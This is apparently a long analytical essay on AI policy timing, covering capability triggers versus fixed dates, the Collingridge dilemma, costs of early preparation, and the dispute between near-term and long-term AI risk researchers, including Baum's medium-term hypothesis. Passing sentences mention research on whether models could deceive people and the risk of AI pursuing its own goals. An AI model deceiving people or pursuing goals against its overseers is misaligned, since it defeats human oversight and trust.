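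Even a clear trigger may have no effect. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating capabilities as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and gained consumers very quickly, and policy didn't change dramatically after either. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the response must then fit circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use triggers to make officials reconsider their plans. This is more realistic, though a government can easily reconsider its plans without acting.

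Fixed dates fail when the people who have to act aren't ready in time, or when the technology arrives before the date. The EU has had both problems with the same law. Dates are better for work that takes a known time, such as training inspectors, and for reviews that officials would otherwise put off. Capability triggers are better for protections that are burdensome to apply before they are needed. A law could combine the two by applying a rule on a fixed date or when a named capability appears, whichever comes first, provided that someone other than the developer tests for the capability.

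Neither suits every policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie help for displaced workers to observed changes in jobs and wages, because AI's capabilities are a poor guide to when people will lose their jobs. But unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so governments have to build them before they see the losses. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

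### Does looking 5 to 15 years ahead still make sense?

Governments face the same timing problem with most new technologies. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, which people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that it is hard to change.

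*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay published by the University of Cambridge, applies the dilemma to AI. Work on near-term AI tends to react to mistakes. Algorithmic bias, for example, became a widely recognised problem after reports of racial bias in software that rated offenders for parole. Work on human-level AI, by contrast, is too abstract to guide action now. The essay proposes studying the effects that current research could have in the next 5 to 15 years. This period could be a "sweet spot", close enough to foresee from existing trends but far enough away that the effects are not yet entrenched.

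The essay cites nothing later than 2020, so its period probably ran from about 2025 to 2035. One test of the proposal is the essay's own warning that advanced language models might become a regular part of fake online personas. The subject was well chosen and foreseeable from the trends of 2020. But ChatGPT, which could write such a persona's posts, came out in November 2022, before the period began.

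If foresight is limited by the amount of technical progress rather than the number of years, the range may now be shorter. At METR's original estimate of one doubling in task length every seven months, 5 to 15 years contain about 9 to 26 doublings. At the more recent rate of one every 129 days, the same progress takes about 3 to 9 years. This rough calculation treats task length as a measure of all progress, which it isn't, and assumes that the recent rate will continue. Still, the result is in line with the five years that Saeri and colleagues chose for their panel.

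If 3 to 9 years is about right, slow institutions will struggle to act in time. A law that takes seven years to come into force would do so near the end of that period, after many of the effects it was meant to shape had become entrenched. Some effects, such as those of releasing a model's weights, become entrenched immediately, so by the time they are visible they are no longer easy to prevent.

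Other effects still develop at the old speed. Hospitals, schools and air forces replace their staff and equipment over decades, and faster progress in AI doesn't shorten medical training. A range of 5 to 15 years is still sensible for planning how many radiologists are needed or how to design a bomber, and may even be too short. The range should depend on how quickly both AI and whatever it affects can change.

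Parson and colleagues also describe this dilemma, but call it "not absolute or categorical". People can avoid the worst of it by making decisions that are easy to reverse, because these require less foresight. Examples include a purchasing contract that lets the buyer change the software and a law with a review date.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

Planners who know how far ahead to look must still decide how much to spend preparing for something that may not happen. A common argument for preparing for early AGI is that being unprepared is much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments might respond with chaotic regulation. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in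 the 2020s will have paid early for skilled staff and ways of testing AI, both of which are useful anyway.

The argument amounts to a simple inequality. Preparing is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the AI arrives early, L is the loss that preparation would then prevent, and C is the cost of preparing. If L is 100 and C is 5, anyone who puts p above 5% should prepare, so even people who think early AGI is unlikely could agree to do so.

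Sarma and colleagues also give the counterargument that C is larger than it looks. Premature rules favour big companies that can afford to comply over start-ups that can't. They can hold back open-source developers, concentrating power in a few laboratories, and hinder the use of AI for defence against attacks. They may also deter people from starting research, and the inventions lost this way can't be counted. If these hidden harms raise C from 5 to 20, preparing makes sense only for someone who puts p above 20%. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any precaution, because if L is large enough, even a tiny p will outweigh any C.

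The objection is strong against binding rules but much weaker against other kinds of preparation. If a government hires people who can test AI models and AGI then doesn't arrive for decades, it has wasted some money at most, probably not all it spent, and it hasn't stopped anyone from developing AI. Sarma and colleagues themselves conclude that security policy should assume the earlier plausible dates, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building ways to test for it too soon. Someone who accepts this can still oppose strict rules for systems that don't exist yet.

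However, a harm that is hard to see isn't necessarily large. An opponent of any rule could claim that it prevented wonderful inventions, and nobody could disprove the claim. Waiting can also do harm that is hard to see, such as when a biased program rejects people who never learn why. A fair comparison has to estimate the hidden harms on both sides.

The EU's experience provides some evidence that regulating too early and regulating too late can both do harm. The original AI Act required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff knew enough about it. This rule came too early, or was at least too broad. The EU later found that it didn't suit all companies and burdened small ones in particular, so the 2026 amendment only requires companies to support their staff's learning. The same amendment bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Such systems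 had spread widely since the EU adopted the original law, and they harmed many people before the ban took effect in December 2026.

If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some heads of AI companies expect, much of this preparation will be too late. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to begin immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly. By the rule for planning horizons, that means starting with measures that have short lead times, such as getting testers access to models before release. A new statute, by contrast, would not take full effect until about 2034 if it followed the AI Act's timetable.

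## Do the labels divide researchers, and is there a medium term that both sides care about?

People apply the labels to researchers as well as to AI systems. In 2023, researchers who study the harms of existing AI and researchers who fear far more capable systems argued in public over whose subject deserved attention. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed it, and some specialists in AI ethics were outraged.

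### The complaint about distraction

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the reactions. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wanted people to spend their time on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these "are actually happening". Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, argued that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, such critics want to push the issue aside, "or into the distant future". The label "long-term" makes it easier to dismiss a risk in this way.

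Calo and Riedl make a claim about cause and effect, while Bryson makes one about motives. Either could be true without the other, since a company could try to distract people and fail, and a sincere warning could distract them by accident.

Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, explains what the causal claim assumes. It holds if there is a fixed pool of attention for everything to do with AI's effects on society, but the pool could also grow:

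change in attention to AI ethics = change in total attention − change in attention to AI safety

Whether more coverage of extinction means less coverage of AI ethics is an empirical question. Suppose newspapers print 100 more articles about extinction. If the total number of articles about AI stays the same, AI ethics gets 100 fewer. If the total rises by 40, AI ethics gets 60 fewer. But if the extinction stories make editors more curious about AI and the total rises by 120, AI ethics gets 20 more.

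Häggström also finds that demands for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. This imbalance doesn't show that the ethicists are wrong, because people losing attention have more reason to complain than people gaining it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and finds several of them weak. One version is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may have led to the talk. Even if the talk caused the hype, more hype would not necessarily mean less work on present harms. According to the paper, technology executives can still distract from those harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead.

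### Three experiments on 10,800 people

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one experiment.

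Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. If the complaint about distraction is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

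| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

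As expected, the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Five of the six results on immediate harm are increases, but only the increase of 0.18 is clearly more than chance after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran.

The one decrease, of 0.42 points, is what we would expect if the complaint were right. After the correction, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The third experiment tested the same effect and found a small increase. The P value for that increase implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true drop of 0.42 is unlikely. The third experiment also had more participants, each of whom rated every statement, whereas those in the second rated one per category. Its result is therefore more reliable, although the experiment would have missed an effect that occurs only in Britain.

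A bigger limitation is that a rating scale doesn't force participants to choose between the risks. They can rate both kinds nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which stories to put on the front page. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

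Häggström cites two earlier studies that suggest the same thing. One found that AI ethics gained substantial attention and resources in the months after the two open letters, though other events of 2023 could explain this. The other, an experiment, found that people first exposed to AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on AI ethics.

Campaigners who want the public to act on the risk of extinction from AI might do better to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. But people persuaded this way may support rules on chatbots and still oppose a limit on more capable models.

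### Funding, laws and research groups

People who make budgets and laws face stricter limits than readers do. If a foundation has $100 million to give and spends $60 million on preventing extinction, it has $40 million left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

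AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that concern about long-term AI is already distracting from present harms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it paid for also placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about long-term AI have money and access. To show distraction, Loi and colleagues would also need to show that work on present harms lost money or votes as a result, since Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent the $336 million on an unrelated cause such as malaria.

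Legislators have also paid attention to immediate problems, not only to the risks that futurists emphasize. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The Lords still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The EU's AI Act covers both biased hiring software and the systemic risks of the most advanced models. The EU postponed the rules on hiring software but not those on advanced models, mainly because the technical standards were late.

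Researchers work in fairly separate groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected through at most five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

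The 83.1% figure overstates the separation. Among authors with at least two relevant papers, 51% were mixed rather than purely safety or purely ethics. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the camps depend heavily on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers co-author papers in general.

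A map of co-authors also cannot show that the labels caused the division. Specialists can publish mostly with each other without being hostile to other groups, as heart surgeons do. Roytburg and Miller think that mistrust between the camps contributes to the division and that policy documents now repeat it, but they did not measure either.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Several proposals for cooperation start from the links between near-term and long-term issues. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* argues that people who worry about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could affect later outcomes. It also suggests that those focused on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

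*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the first link more specific by arguing that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds AGI. For instance, a society in which AI has weakened democratic debate may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. Futurists who accept this argument have reason to work on disinformation because of their own concern about existential risk.

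Other disagreements may never go away, and *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes working around them. It borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support a particular measure without settling their disagreement about principles, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is appropriate when the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

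Stix and Maas suggest four areas where this could work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of people from manipulation and opaque surveillance. In the last area, a presentist and a futurist can support the same law for different reasons. The presentist may want to stop companies from steering their customers, while the futurist may fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

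Some historical evidence suggests that a united field has more influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. Two cases can't prove much, especially since governments had their own reasons for wanting the treaty.

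Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks of such agreements. An agreement may collapse when AI changes, because nobody has worked out what it depends on. Agreeing too soon may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible development", which commits nobody to anything.

A panel on European AI governance suggests how the two camps might agree on a concrete measure. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 policymakers, academics and others in two rounds in mid-2024. Several panellists were more concerned about near- to mid-term risks to society than about existential risk. When asked about threats to democracy, 55% chose the concentration of power and 41% chose algorithmic discrimination. In the second round, 84% thought it important to give the EU's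 AI Office and national authorities enough resources to enforce the AI Act. Either camp could support this for its own reasons, because better-funded authorities could deal with both biased software and dangerous models.

The panel is too small to represent European experts. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, but only about one in seven took part, and two of the first-round participants came from industry. The article appeared in December 2025, but the answers are more than two years old.

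### Can both camps use the same scale?

Sætra and Danaher recommend the methods that companies use to manage ordinary risks, such as the risk matrix, which places each risk by its likelihood and impact. In their tentative example, extinction from runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination is almost certain but has a lower overall impact. A chemicals company already works this way when it prevents spills this year and prepares for a future in which its whole business may have to change, without having to decide which is the "real" risk.

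They also want people to separate the question of how likely and how bad a particular risk is from the political question of who benefits when everyone talks about it. Bryson's suspicions about the 2023 statement belong to the second question and have no bearing on how likely extinction is. But they could be a good reason to keep the companies that signed the statement from writing the rules.

A matrix can change the debate if both sides are willing to fill it in. Saeri's panel did something similar when it judged very different risks by the same levels of harm. Presentists often emphasise the concentration of power, while futurists often emphasise AI that pursues its own goals. The panel thought that, without new safeguards, the two risks were about equally likely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

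Some critics reject the scale. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that many people see measuring risk as itself political, because choosing what to measure favours certain interests. They cite the linguist Emily Bender, who said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but reject a debate that revolves around AGI, partly because it treats AGI as inevitable when people could still decide whether to build it. They also object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, because if trillions of future lives count, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present violation of human rights. They conclude that as long as such calculations dominate, "genuine dialogue remains impossible", because one framework will always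 override the other.

This is a strong objection to longtermism, but a fear of extinction doesn't require longtermism. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive equals 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Häggström, who used to rely on longtermist arguments in public, now prefers to say that AI might kill us and our families within years. Loi and colleagues could still reply that the 1% is a guess presented as a measurement, and that rights shouldn't be traded against expected deaths. Their remaining disagreement with Häggström would then be about evidence and ethics, and have little to do with the distant future.

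### Baum's medium-term hypothesis

Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* proposes the medium-term hypothesis, which holds that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the issues it raises are important to both presentists and futurists. Presentists tend to value feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists care more about great capability and extreme consequences. The medium term might have enough of these qualities to interest both groups. It could instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and not important enough for futurists.

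The hypothesis can hold in two ways. The technology may carry over, so that systems resembling today's also shape AGI, or the social issues may carry over, as with autonomous weapons. Presentists ask whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, which the AI of 2020 could not do adequately but later AI might. Futurists fear that competition over such weapons could contribute to a race to build AGI.

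Both ways need some continuity, which is more likely if the medium term is short. Suppose presentists care about the next p years, futurists care about the last f years before AGI, and AGI is T years away. The two periods overlap if:

p + f > T

If p is 5 and f is 10, the dead zone lasts 9 years when AGI is 24 years away and 485 years when AGI is 500 years away. If AGI is three years away, both camps are interested in the whole period. Baum drew similar sketches without numbers and stressed that their shapes were only illustrative.

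He asked whether presentists and futurists should care about the medium term, given what they value, not whether they actually did. He examined four areas and found mixed support for the idea that they should. The years since 2020 provide a better test because they include systems that were medium-term when he wrote.

### How Baum's four areas turned out

Baum found the strongest support in governance institutions, because they tend to last. His main example was the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed and modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. He thought the partnership might last as long, and might take up long-term issues if people who cared about them joined.

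The partnership began in June 2020 and merged in July 2024 with the AI work of the OECD, which had hosted its secretariat. It kept its name but did not become an independent counterpart to the climate panel. Other projects have moved closer to that role, including the *International AI Safety Report* and a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Roytburg and Miller complain that international safety reports have largely neglected bias and fairness, so even a durable institution may serve one camp better than the other. The AI Act is a better example for Baum's argument because it addresses both camps' concerns and has no planned end, though the EU has already had to amend it.

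His second area was collective action, or getting rival developers to do what is good for all of them, such as not cutting corners on safety. He thought governments would play only a partial role because treaties are hard to negotiate. His view still looks right. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues found that 86% of their panel wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely.

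Baum also considered whether chip manufacturers could make developers cooperate, but doubted that they had enough incentive. Governments have used chips as leverage instead. Most notably, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it did so to gain an advantage over a rival rather than to encourage collective action.

For voluntary cooperation, he pointed to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group that had recently gained its first Chinese member, Baidu. Baidu left in June 2020, within weeks of the paper's publication. Developers have since adopted their own safety frameworks, but they did not pause in response to the 2023 letter. Both camps care about collective action, as the hypothesis requires, but their shared interest has produced little of it.

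The third area was companies. Baum worried about "AGI profit–R&D synergy", in which research towards AGI earns short-term profits, because it would give companies a financial reason to resist limits on that research. He left open whether this would happen, but it has, at least in terms of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots and coding agents based on the same line of models that they hope will lead to AGI, and they use those agents in their own research.

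The problem Baum had in mind depends less on current profit than it seems. A company can sell a popular model and still lose money because it spends even more on the next one. But if investors expect AGI research to pay off, they will finance it through years of losses, and the company will have much the same reason to oppose restrictions as a profitable one.

He was less accurate about how companies would argue. He thought they might cast doubt on AI's risks, as tobacco firms had done with cancer. Instead, the heads of several leading companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to Ojanen and colleagues, leading AI companies often cite a race to AGI as a reason to limit oversight. Presentists who fear concentrated power and futurists who fear a reckless race are therefore worried about the same few companies. This is probably the best support for the hypothesis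 in any of the four areas.

The last area was militaries. In 2020, Baum found that they were already paying attention to AGI, but that their known projects were mostly small grants to academic groups. He thought they could be a constructive voice on safety because they want reliable weapons, but that this would depend on peace. He quotes Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research, who was asked whether the United States would keep opposing autonomous weapons. Schuette recalled that the country had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and answered, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?", suggesting that its position could change after an attack.

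Baum was right that militaries would stay involved. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. So far it has mainly bought from the companies closest to AGI rather than taking over their work. The condition of peace has not held, because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both countries have since used drones with some ability to guide themselves to a target. Both camps of researchers have reason to care about this, but war makes it harder for either camp to get the restraint it wants.

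### Have short forecasts removed the medium term?

Under the shortest forecasts, there is little separate medium term. If AI overtakes the best human experts before 2028, futurists worry about the same years that presentists already care about, so there is no dead zone. If AGI arrives in 2050, the earlier values of 5 and 10 years would leave a dead zone from the end of 2031 to the end of 2040.

Few people have studied the medium term, whatever its length. Baum cites Parson and two colleagues, who suggest that researchers' disciplines and methods lead them to either the near term or the long term. According to *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, existing ways of exploring the future tend to favour either deep technical expertise or a wide range of participants, and the medium term needs both. A shorter medium term makes combining them harder because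 it leaves less time to develop new methods.

Yet the camps have not reconciled, even though large language models removed the gap in time and gave them a common subject, as Baum had hoped the medium term would. Presentists studied the models' biases and false statements, while futurists studied whether the models could deceive people or help someone build a weapon. The dispute over distraction became more prominent after the release of ChatGPT.

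An early date also does nothing to persuade presentists who ignore AGI because the evidence seems speculative. Loi and colleagues cited the confidence of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company could build AGI as an example of treating AGI as inevitable.
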